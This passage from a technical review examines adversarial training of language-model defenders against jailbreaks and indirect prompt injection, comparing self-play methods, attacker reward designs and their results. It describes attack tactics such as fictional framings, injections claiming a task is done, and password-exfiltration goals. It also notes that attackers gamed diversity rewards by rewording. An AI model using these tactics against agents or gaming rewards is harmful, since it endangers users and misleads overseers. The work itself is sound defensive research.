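| WildGuardTest, disguised harmful requests | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
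| HarmBench, stored attacks | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play beat the baseline on the first two tests for all five models. But WildJailbreak is close to the training data, because the starting requests came from its plain versions. On DAN, which is less like the training data, self-play did slightly worse than the baseline for four of the five models.

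Without the extra fine-tuning, self-play had a clearer advantage on the Qwen models. For the 14-billion-parameter model, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 27.2% of the time, compared with 51.4% for the baseline, and DAN attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 12.2%. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, fell from 37% to 21%. The fine-tuning restored the win rate but made the model somewhat less robust.

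The baseline also makes it hard to attribute the difference to co-training. The paper describes the baseline's training data as static attacks, but the appendix indicates that these were the plain starting requests. So only the self-play defender trained on disguised requests, and it trained on 50% more examples. Training against a frozen attacker that disguised the same requests might have helped just as much.

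Liu and colleagues also ran new attacks directly against the trained models. PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which plans multi-turn conversations, still succeeded on 66% of goals, down from 76%. They compared these results only with the original model, so the results don't separate the effect of self-play from that of the rest of the training either.

The training left MMLU scores almost unchanged. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions about format and length, the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 80.4% to 74.3%. The baseline's score fell to 74.6%, so self-play doesn't seem to be the cause.

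In the same paper, self-play preserved usefulness much better than latent adversarial training did. Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.4% of a set of harmless requests after latent training and 94.8% after self-play. The latent training may have been badly tuned, since a published latent-trained Llama 3 model answered 62% of the same kind of requests when Paulus and colleagues tested it.

### Separate models with separate goals

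Paulus and colleagues argue against using one model for both roles, because a model that writes harmful attacks when instructed to is unsafe as a defender, and its safety training can make it refuse to attack. Self-RedTeam had the second problem with Llama 3.1 8B, which refused to write roughly 25% of the attacks in a sample. The Qwen models refused at most 0.11%. AdvGame, the system built by Paulus and colleagues, trains two separate models, and its Llama attacker starts from a version already modified not to refuse.

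AdvGame also drops the zero-sum scoring that would let the attacker win by making the defender write gibberish. Its judge compares pairs of outputs by these rules:

| Starting request | Defender's better reply | Attacker's better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflects better, with safe information on a related subject | Gets a reply that complies more fully |
| Harmless | Complies more fully | Gets a reply that deflects more |

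To win, the attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse, which is much closer to what a jailbreaker does.

The argument is sensible, but the paper doesn't include a zero-sum version that is otherwise identical. The nearest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame trained with GRPO, which differs mainly in having separate models and the new goals. On Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against this version and 41.1% of the time against Self-RedTeam. The gaps on HarmBench and DAN were only two to five points. Either the separate models or the new goals could explain these differences.

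The full method did much better. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when Paulus and colleagues ran them directly against each version of Qwen2.5-7B, using HarmBench's test requests. In the last column, AdvGame's own attacker gets ten prompts per request, and the attack counts as a success if any of them works.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
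| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's defender had never trained on PAIR or TAP, so this is good evidence of robustness to other ways of searching for readable attacks. The GCG results bear on whether training on readable attacks protects a model against suffixes, which the studies from 2022 to 2024 left open. Both methods cut GCG's success rate by more than half on Qwen and by about two-fifths on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of that reduction may come from ordinary refusal training. Neither comparison rules this out, because neither includes a model trained only to refuse plain requests.

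Qwen lost little benign utility. Its MMLU score stayed at 71.8%, and the share of disguised harmless requests it answered fell from 100% to 94.4%. On Llama, that share fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the weaker Llama attacker produced too few convincing disguises for harmless requests, so the defender learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. DAN prompts still worked on this Llama model 42.0% of the time, down from 49.3%, whereas Circuit Breakers and latent training had brought the rate on the closely related Llama 3 to 1% or less.

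AdvGame also has the control that Self-RedTeam lacks. In one version, the attacker learned to write in the required format but not to succeed. It still rewrote every request, and the defender still trained on the results. Two other versions changed the judge and the way the program generated training examples. All the results below are attack success rates on stored prompts for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
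|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each output separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of recent models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker made almost no difference on HarmBench, but it halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and cut it by about a third on DAN. This supports co-training, though the other two choices mattered more. The benefit might be larger against attackers that search for new prompts, but the paper tested those attackers only on the fully trained versions.

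### Training the attacker first

Bullwinkel and colleagues train AdvGRPO's attacker in stages before co-training it with the defender, because it is easier to deflect weak attacks than to discover good ones.

In the first stage, the attacker learns to write one prompt per goal against a frozen GPT-4.1. This raised a Qwen2.5-14B attacker's success rate on HarmBench from 33.0% to 79.5%. In the second stage, the attacker learns to hold a conversation and adapt to each reply, which raised the rate to 91.0%. Removing a model's refusals was not a substitute for this training, since a version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusals succeeded only 14% of the time, whether it wrote one prompt or several.

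The co-training experiments take an attacker from the first stage and set it against Qwen2.5-7B. The two models take turns training, ten steps at a time, for up to 500 steps in all. GPT-4.1 serves as the judge and rates each reply from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the goal (*a*), how harmful it is (*c*) and how detailed it is (*d*). The attack score is

$$\mathcal A=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

A reply rated 9, 6 and 4 gets 0.45. A long, harmful reply on the wrong subject gets zero, so the attacker can't earn a reward by changing the subject. A similar formula scores the attacker's prompt for keeping to the goal, following its assigned strategy and making sense. The program calculates advantages separately for the two scores before combining them, because if it added the raw scores first, the one that varied more would dominate.

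After co-training with the 14-billion-parameter attacker, the defender's failure rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak and from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN. It answered 88.8% of disguised harmless requests, down from 99.2%, and its MMLU score hardly changed. The paper lists these results beside AdvGame's, but AdvGame's figures come from a study that used a different judge. Even the original Qwen2.5-7B fails on 85.9% of WildJailbreak prompts in this paper and 69.6% in that study, so the figures can't show which method is better.

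Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the training three times with the first stage and three times without it. The failure rate on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8% with the first stage and 32.1% when the attacker started untrained. The standard deviations were 5.4 and 16.9 points, so with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. They didn't try freezing the attacker while the defender trained, and they tested the defender on existing benchmarks instead of searching for new attacks against it. The paper shows that staged co-training can work, but not how much the co-training itself contributes.

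In AdvGame, training the attacker lowered the failure rate by eight points on WildJailbreak and five on DAN. If AdvGame's runs vary as much as AdvGRPO's, part of that benefit could be chance too.

### Whether co-training keeps attacks varied

Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO seem to disagree about mode collapse. Liu and colleagues took about 250 attacks from late in training and had GPT-4o assign each to one of 35 known tactics. When the attacker had trained alone against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, placing the request in a detailed story or setting. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8%. They also calculated an effective number of tactics from the share *p* of attacks that used each one:

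$$2^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$$

On this measure, four equally common tactics would score 4. The attacker trained alone scored 1.9 and the self-play attacker scored 4.6. Five tactics still made up about 99% of the self-play attacks, so that attacker used several tactics but left most of the 35 unused.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, warn that their attackers settle on a narrow set of stories, usually a request for help with a thriller or crime novel. When they rewarded the attacker for less predictable word choices, the settings became more varied, including documentaries and training courses, but the basic trick stayed the same and the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. They suggest that narrow attacks may explain why the co-trained defender still failed on many DAN prompts, which are very different from a novelist's request. This is plausible, but they haven't tested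 it by training a defender on more varied attacks.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The detailed measurements for AdvGRPO come from attackers trained against a frozen GPT-4.1, and Self-RedTeam's attacker also collapsed when its opponent was frozen. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that co-training has the same problem but give no comparable measurements for it.

If AdvGRPO's co-trained attackers did stay narrower, several parts of its set-up could explain why. The attackers had already trained against a frozen model, so they may have been narrow when co-training began. They earned a reward for following an assigned strategy, and AdvGRPO didn't try giving one attacker several strategies. GRPO also reinforces whichever story works best among attempts at the same goal. Self-RedTeam's attacker started without training against a frozen model, rewrote a wide range of requests,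 and had to disguise harmless ones as well. It also reasoned before writing, and without this step its attacks were the least varied of all.

The two papers also measure variety differently. Self-RedTeam counts tactics across many goals, while AdvGRPO compares eight attempts at each goal. Attacks framed as a novel, a documentary and a training course could all count as one tactic under Self-RedTeam's method but as quite different texts under AdvGRPO's.

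Other co-training experiments suggest that training against an opponent that also learns isn't always enough. In *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), self-play made a DeepSeek-based attacker use more fictional openings and cover stories. The trained Qwen defender cut attack success by 68.3% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and by 52.6% on WildJailbreak, but these tests used the untrained attacker. In early experiments for *GPT-Red*, training against several defenders at once made the attacks more varied than training against one.

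Less varied attacks don't always produce a weaker defender. When neither version of Self-RedTeam had the extra fine-tuning, the version without reasoning resisted WildJailbreak attacks better than the version with reasoning on the smallest Qwen model, but slightly worse on the two larger ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the version without reasoning resisted nearly all of these attacks but answered only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests.

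### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues make the theoretical case for training attacker and defender together by proving that a defender at equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. In their game, an unsafe reply scores −1 and any safe reply, even a refusal, scores at least 0. The defender is trained to maximize the score and the attacker to minimize it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at an equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could hold the score at −1 by sending that prompt every time, so the equilibrium score must already be −1. But the defender could raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so this is not an equilibrium.

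This argument assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt. Language models usually sample their replies, in which case the proof shows only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. Suppose a model answers one prompt with a safe, helpful reply (score 1) half the time and an unsafe reply (score −1) the other half. The average is 0, so the attacker may have no reason to use that prompt, and the defender then has no reason to improve on it. The stricter equilibrium in MAGIC would exclude this case because it also covers attacks that the attacker never uses.

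The actual Self-RedTeam game also discourages the defender from refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues treat this as a restriction on the allowed defenders and say the proof carries over unchanged. But the proof depends on the defender being able to refuse everything, which the restriction forbids. The proof can be repaired with the stronger assumption that some allowed defender is safe on every prompt and still answers harmless ones.

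AdvGame isn't zero-sum, so it needs a different argument. Paulus and colleagues include a penalty for moving away from the original model, and show that for each attack *x* the best distribution over replies is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the original model, R is the defender's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a best reply to every attack, the attacker also has a single best strategy, so the game has exactly one equilibrium. This doesn't make every reply safe. Suppose the original model gives an unsafe reply half the time, and a safe one earns 0.5 more reward. With β = 0.1, the value in their experiments, the odds of an unsafe reply fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The model would still fail about 0.7% of the time.

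Both arguments also assume that the defender can choose its reply to each prompt independently. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves one reply can make another worse. In AdvGame's formula, the best reply can also depend on whether the original request was harmful, but the defender receives only the rewritten version and has to infer this from it.

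Training also covers very few of the possible prompts. A Self-RedTeam run uses at most 26,000 starting requests and rewrites half of them, so the defender trains on at most about 13,000 attacks and gets no direct signal about any others. If the judge mistakes a harmful reply for a safe one, training treats it as safe, so even at an exact equilibrium the defender could still give harmful replies that the judge fails to detect.

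Nor do repeated improvements by both sides have to lead to an equilibrium. Take a game with the loss θδ, where the defender adjusts θ to lower the loss and the attacker adjusts δ to raise it. The equilibrium is at θ = δ = 0. Suppose they start at θ = 0.1 and δ = 0, and both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-0.1\,\delta,\qquad \delta\leftarrow\delta+0.1\,\theta$$

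Each side's step improves its result against the opponent's current position, but together the two sides spiral away from the equilibrium. After 200 steps, they are about 2.7 times as far from it as when they started.

Averaging over time can reduce this circling, because positions on opposite sides of the equilibrium partly cancel. AdvGame generates its attacks and replies from running averages of both models' recent parameters, an idea from earlier work on computing equilibria. Without the averages, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 49.5% of the time instead of 8.5%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to its latest changes, which would also happen if the two models were circling.

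## Does a more successful attacker produce better training data?

A more successful attacker doesn't always produce better training data. In one direct comparison, an attacker broke twice as many training tasks as another, but the defender trained on its attacks failed more often against new attacks than the defender trained on the other's. The comparison was too small to show that success makes an attacker's data worse. The more successful attacker may have gained its extra successes by repeating a few tricks, as the attacker in Perez and colleagues' experiments did when it kept asking about being invisible.

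The comparison comes from *PIPETTE*, a paper on indirect prompt injection by He and colleagues. They trained defenders on attacks from two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and then built their own attacker, which is rewarded for finding new strategies.

### How RL-Hammer and PISmith learn

Both attackers learn with GRPO, which gets no signal when every attempt at a goal fails. Against a well-defended model, nearly all attempts fail at first.

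RL-Hammer avoids this problem by attacking an easy target and a well-defended one at the same time. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker part of the reward for breaking one target and the full reward for breaking both. The attacker can therefore learn from the easy target, and some of the tricks it learns also work on the well-defended one. They also dropped the usual KL penalty so the attacker could move further from its original way of writing. On InjecAgent, a set of fairly simple injection tasks, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, while an attacker trained only on the easy target never succeeded.

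*PISmith* uses a single target and changes GRPO in two ways. First, it gives rare successes more weight. If one attempt in a group of 15 succeeds, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of about 3.7, which PISmith multiplies by about 4.5. Second, it adds a bonus for entropy (the randomness of the attacker's word choices) when entropy drops too low. The bonus shrinks as the success rate rises and reaches its minimum once half the attempts succeed.

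Both changes helped against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections. With both, single attempts succeeded 87% of the time on average over 13 sets of tasks. The rate fell to 57% without the extra weight, 9% without the entropy bonus and 5% without either.

Both papers present their attackers as tools for testing defences, and *PISmith* leaves the training of defenders to future work.

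### Defenders trained on the two sets of attacks

He et al. ran each attacker for 250 steps on their 560 training tasks, each pairing a user's task with an injected one. They saved every injection that worked during the run, then trained fresh copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each attacker's collection.

Some defenders learned through supervised training, copying what the original model did with clean material. Others learned through reinforcement learning, in which the defender chooses its own actions and earns a reward for finishing the user's task safely.

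On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the training tasks at least once and RL-Hammer broke 33.39%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 27.32% and 25.18%.

The researchers then tested the defenders on the 40 test tasks with three unseen attacks. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting, and the other two, TAP and a genetic search, are adaptive searches. The table gives the worst-case rate across the three attacks, with the number of failures in brackets.

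| Defender and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

PISmith's attacks produced the less robust defender in three of the four rows, but the gap is large only in the top row, at 20 points. If the two results in that row came from independent samples of 40, the standard error of the gap would be about 11 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The results in each of the other rows differ by one or two tasks.

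Both defenders faced the same 40 tasks, so the samples aren't independent. The strength of the evidence depends on how many failures they shared, which the paper doesn't report. If all 11 of one defender's failures were among the other's 19, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.008. If they had no failures in common, it would give 0.2.

The 40 tasks also overlap, with only 17 different injected tasks among them. All ten tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat program, use the same injected task. A defender that learned to resist it could avoid up to ten failures, more than the eight that separate the two Qwen defenders in the top row.

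The Llama rows are less informative about the effect of attacker success, because the two attackers broke almost the same share of Llama's training tasks. In one of the two Qwen rows, training against the more successful attacker produced the more robust defender, and in the other it produced the less robust one. The data therefore show that doubling an attacker's success rate doesn't guarantee a more robust defender, but they don't show that it makes the defender less robust.

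### New wording for an old strategy

He and colleagues suspect that the attackers mostly applied a few strategies to more and more tasks. There is good evidence that RL-Hammer behaves this way. Wen and colleagues found that it usually settled on one pattern, such as a fixed opening and closing wrapped around any request. They point out that a human attacker could then discard the trained model and paste in the pattern by hand. Runs with different random seeds settled on different patterns, so combining several runs might be an easy way to get more variety, though Wen and colleagues didn't train a defender to test this.

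In an earlier paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added RL-Hammer's injections, which clustered around two well-known templates, to a training set of fixed attacks. After training on the enlarged set, Qwen3-4B became more vulnerable to one unseen kind of attack, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, or by about 21 cases in 420.

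The paper presents this as a failure to generalise, but the average success rate of its five unseen attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. Those five included the two templates that RL-Hammer had rediscovered, so much of the average improvement may have come from attacks that were not really unseen.

An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for variety. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why attackers repeat themselves. Reinforcement learning makes prompts that have already worked more likely, and the usual reward doesn't favour prompts the attacker hasn't tried before. Randomness alone doesn't solve this, because an attacker can keep choosing at random among the same few prompts.

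Their attacker receives a *curiosity reward* for each prompt that differs from all its earlier ones. One part of the reward uses Self-BLEU to measure how much wording the prompts share. Another compares sentence embeddings, which should detect similar meanings expressed in different words. As the attacker repeats a strategy, the curiosity reward for it falls, which encourages the attacker to try others.

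In a test that involved adding a few words to the start of a film review, this attacker got about as many toxic continuations as ordinary reinforcement learning did, with much more varied prompts. Against models that follow instructions, its prompts were more varied and also got more toxic replies. These experiments measured how varied and successful the attacks were, but not what a defender would learn from them. They also measured variety with Self-BLEU and embedding distance, the same quantities the attacker had learned to improve.

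Wen and colleagues added several diversity rewards to RL-Hammer, and each made the attacks look far more varied while keeping their success rate at 97% or above. But when they read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy. An attacker rewarded for different wording changed capitalization and swapped words, while one rewarded for different embeddings put an irrelevant question before the same injection.

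A language-model judge also misjudged the attacks. It rated their similarity at 0.96 out of 1 without a diversity reward, and at 0.01 with one based on embeddings.

PISmith's entropy bonus has a similar weakness, because the attacker can earn it by rephrasing the same attack. The bonus also shrinks once the attacker has found something that works, which is when maximising success most favours repetition.

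Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change the attacker's aim instead of adding a bonus. They learn to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If the only two possible attacks have rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, an attacker that only maximises reward will always use the better one, whereas a GFlowNet will use them 60% and 40% of the time. This keeps the attacker from repeating a single prompt, but a strategy that can be worded in a thousand ways may still appear far more often than one that can be worded in ten.

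Lee and colleagues used this approach to produce training data for defenders. A paper by He and colleagues cites that work as evidence that robustness to unseen jailbreaks depends on the variety of the training attacks as well as their number. Yun and colleagues' five-round experiments also suggest this, since training on attacks from all the rounds gave much broader protection than training on attacks from one attacker.

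### A dictionary of strategies

If an attacker can raise its diversity reward just by changing the wording, the reward needs to compare strategies. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues developed a way to do this for jailbreaks. According to He and colleagues, the paper found that later jailbreaks often reuse and recombine strategies from earlier ones. This would explain why training on varied attacks can protect a model against new ones, since a model that has learned to resist individual strategies may also resist new combinations of them.

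He and colleagues adapted the method for prompt injection in an attacker called PIPETTE-Red. It builds a dictionary of strategies in four steps:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it diverts the target from the user's task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm finds 32 basic strategies, also lists of numbers, that can be combined to reproduce the explanations.
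4. A language model writes a name and description for each basic strategy, based on the explanations closest to it.

If the columns of X are the explanations, the columns of D are the basic strategies and Γ holds the weights for combining them, the third step solves

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\,\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\,\|\Gamma\|_1$$

where no column of D may be longer than 1. The left-hand term is small when the combinations reproduce the explanations accurately. The other term adds up the sizes of all the weights, which favours explaining each injection with only a few strategies. For example, an injection might be mostly "pretend the user's task is already finished", with some "present the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list".

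To judge a new injection, the program finds the strategies in the dictionary that best reproduce its explanation. A language model then grades how fully those strategies account for the injection. The result is the *explainability score*, ES, which runs from 0 for an unfamiliar strategy to 1 for a familiar one. The attacker's *coverage reward* is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\Phi_{\text{attacker}}\,(1-\mathrm{ES})$$

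where Φ<sub>attacker</sub> is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it doesn't.

The web page about volcanoes might try to make the homework tutor advertise pencils by claiming that the summary is finished and a new task has begun. If this strategy is already in the dictionary, ES is 1 and the coverage reward is zero, however original the wording. If the page instead lists the advertisement among the tutor's remaining jobs, ES might be 0.25. The reward would then be 0.75 if the tutor advertised the pencils and zero if it didn't, so the attacker earns no coverage reward for strange text that fails.

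The attacker also gets the usual reward for success, which counts twice as much as coverage. Every 25 steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary from its old entries and any successful injections that scored below 0.5. Keeping the old entries stops the attacker from earning rewards by reusing earlier strategies.

### Results with more varied attacks

He and colleagues used the same score to check whether the attackers had stopped finding new strategies. They built dictionaries from each attacker's successful attacks up to various points in training, then measured how well these dictionaries explained ChatInject attacks that none of the attackers had seen. RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first 50 steps. PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models.

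Its attacks also produced the most robust defenders in all four settings. For defenders trained with reinforcement learning, the worst-case attack success rate was 20.0% on Qwen3-4B and 10.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. With supervised training, it was 2.5% and 5.0%. Across the four settings, the defenders failed 15 of 160 tests, compared with 33 after training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 43 after training on PISmith's. The 160 tests repeat the same 40 tasks four times, so they are weaker evidence than 160 separate tasks would be, but the advantage is consistent.

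Besides variety, attack success and training set size could also explain the result. PIPETTE-Red was also the most successful attacker, breaking 70.54% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-3.1-8B, and it produced the largest training sets. On their own, its results fit the idea that a more successful attacker produces better data.

The comparison between PIPETTE-Red and PISmith on Qwen3-4B is more useful because the two attackers had similar success rates. PIPETTE-Red supplied 8,299 injections and PISmith 7,132. A training set 16% larger is unlikely to explain a fall from 19 failures to 8 under reinforcement learning, especially since PISmith's set was 67% larger than RL-Hammer's and did no better.

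But the attackers differed in other ways. PIPETTE-Red practised on 12 tasks in each step and the others on four, so over the whole run it attacked each task about five times on average, while the others attacked each task fewer than two times. More varied practice helps an attacker. Training PISmith on three kinds of task instead of one raised the success rate of its single attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B from 87% to 99%. PIPETTE-Red also began with some training on simple fixed attacks, which may have given it a wider range of strategies from the start.

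A fairer test would give all the attackers the same practice and train each defender on the same number of injections. An even better test would run PIPETTE-Red with the coverage reward switched off and everything else unchanged.

He's team came close to that experiment in their earlier paper. They ran RL-Hammer with and without a very similar reward, divided each run into 50-step phases, and trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase. ChatInject's success rate against these defenders rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last without the reward, and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The trend favours the reward, but the final rates differ by only five points, and the lowest rate reported with the reward is the same as the first-phase rate without it.

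That paper also compares fixed attacks with a trained attacker that had the diversity reward. A genetic search succeeded 50.0% of the time against a Qwen3-4B defender trained on the fixed attacks and 17.5% against one trained on the attacker's output. This is good evidence that a trained attacker can produce better data than a handful of templates, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diversity reward.

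Nobody has checked the grader's explainability scores against people's judgements, and the judge in the RL-Hammer experiments was easily misled about variety. ChatInject is a single kind of attack, so a dictionary that explains it well may miss other strategies. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that low coverage is the only cause of the difference between the defenders.

*AutoPI* measures coverage with a fixed list of injection techniques instead of a learned dictionary. The fixed list makes attackers easier to compare, but it misses techniques that aren't on it. In small samples, it also favours attackers that pack several techniques into one injection. *AutoPI* recommends that red-teamers publish the techniques their successful attacks use, so that developers can see what is missing from a training set. Its experiments measure the coverage, success and cost of the attacks,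 so they don't show whether better coverage on this list would make a defender more robust.

### The cost to ordinary tasks

Training on injections made the models worse at ordinary work. The table gives benign utility, measured here as the share of 97 tasks each model completed with no attack present.

| Defender and training | Before training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
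|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 61.9% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 61.9% | 49.5% | 53.6% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 40.2% | 29.9% | 25.8% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 40.2% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 29.9% |

Some of the apparent robustness probably comes from the model losing ability. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B resisted injections better than it did after reinforcement learning, but it completed 15 ordinary tasks, down from 39.

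On Qwen3-4B, the supervised model trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks had the best result, failing only one of the 40 tests. It still completed 57 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 before training, so lost ability doesn't explain the result. Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks also reduced ability the least in three of the four rows. Varied attacks might make it harder for a defender to rely on a crude rule, such as ignoring anything phrased as a command, but He and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

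They blame part of the loss under reinforcement learning on the reward, which doesn't distinguish obeying the attacker from giving up. Their training method, PIPETTE-Blue, adds two kinds of feedback. The defender must reason before it acts, checking whether the material tries to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's task. A judge model scores this reasoning.

The other addition scores each token that the defender writes. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection. The program can therefore calculate how probable the token would have been if a note had told the defender to ignore the injection (z⁺), and how probable if the note had told it to obey (z⁻):

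$$r_{\text{tok}}=\log\frac{p_\theta(\text{token}\mid z^{+})}{p_\theta(\text{token}\mid z^{-})}$$

A word in the tutor's summary of the volcano page scores 1.1 if its probability is 60% with the note to ignore and 20% with the note to obey. A word in the pencil advertisement scores −3.0 if its probabilities are 2% and 40%. The program limits extreme scores and adds a small fraction of each to the reward signal for the whole task. The defender can then learn which parts of a failed attempt were wrong, even though the overall result was zero.

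After training with this method on PIPETTE-Red's attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks and Llama-3.1-8B completed 40, slightly more than before training. When the researchers removed the token scores, Qwen3-4B completed 59 tasks, and when they also removed the reasoning, it completed 58. These differences are small, but the reasoning had a clearer effect under attack, where it raised the share of user tasks completed from 45.5% to 56.9%.

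The full system also held up well against the genetic search, which was the stronger of the two searches:

| Model | Before training | Another trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

These results combine more varied attacks with a better way of training on them, so they don't show how much each contributed. The search used a small, 4-billion-parameter attacker model, and a stronger one might find more failures. On Qwen3.6-27B, the share of user tasks completed during the search fell from 97.5% to 90.0%.

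PIPETTE-Red collected all its attacks against the original models, so its training data can't cover weaknesses that appeared only after the defenders were trained. He et al. left further rounds of attack and training to future work. They suspect that a new attacker would succeed too rarely against the trained defenders to learn much. RL-Hammer and PISmith were designed to address this problem of sparse rewards.

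## What happened when developers trained production models this way?

OpenAI and Google both trained production models on prompt injections that automatic attackers had found, and both models became harder to attack. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 resisted about 96% of new indirect injections from the attacker that had supplied its training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 improved less evenly, and one search still succeeded 94.6% of the time when the model used a tool that its training had left out.

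### How OpenAI trained its attacker

OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, began as a copy of GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. It was trained by reinforcement learning against several defenders that were also learning. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, and the paper *GPT-Red* calls it the largest documented safety training run.

OpenAI built the practice tasks from ordinary ones. Suppose a user asks the defender to read some emails and list the week's appointments. Just before the defender reads one of the emails, the program pauses it and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send a password to an outside address. GPT-Red can rewrite only that email. It tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits a final version. The program checks that this version obeys the rules, puts it in place and lets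 the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender sends the password, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the list.

In one experiment, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it used its queries to try and refine drafts of an attack than when it spent the same number on separate attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

OpenAI also ran a smaller controlled test of whether the attacker should learn. In each task, a developer's message set a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker wrote a message to make the defender break it. The researchers trained a small GPT-5 model against three attackers:

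- a frozen language model with instructions to attack
- a frozen language model that could also try drafts on the defender
- a language model that learned throughout the run, as the defender did

The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust against held-out direct injections. This is good evidence that a trained attacker is more useful than one given only instructions. It is weaker evidence for training both sides at once, because OpenAI didn't include an attacker that was trained first and then frozen in the comparison.

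The two models showed little sign of cycling without either improving. The researchers saved copies of both models during one run and tested the attackers against the defenders. Later attackers were better at breaking almost every version of the defender, so the attacker seems to have kept its old skills as it learned new ones.

### Why a single defender led to mode collapse

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks because it could earn the reward on task after task with the same trick.

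Using several defenders with different weaknesses changes this. Suppose the attacker faces three homework tutors. One gives away answers when a pupil asks for a play, another when the pupil claims to be a teacher, and the third when the pupil asks for small steps. An attacker that always asks for a play succeeds against only the first tutor, but one that first tries a few drafts to find each tutor's weakness can succeed against all three.

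An early version of GPT-Red learned to adapt its attacks to its opponent. OpenAI trained it against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for one on the other eight, where they often failed. How much this variety helps a defender is less clear, because *GPT-Red* doesn't compare a model trained on attacks from a run against one defender with a model trained on attacks from a run against many.

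### What GPT-5.6 learned from

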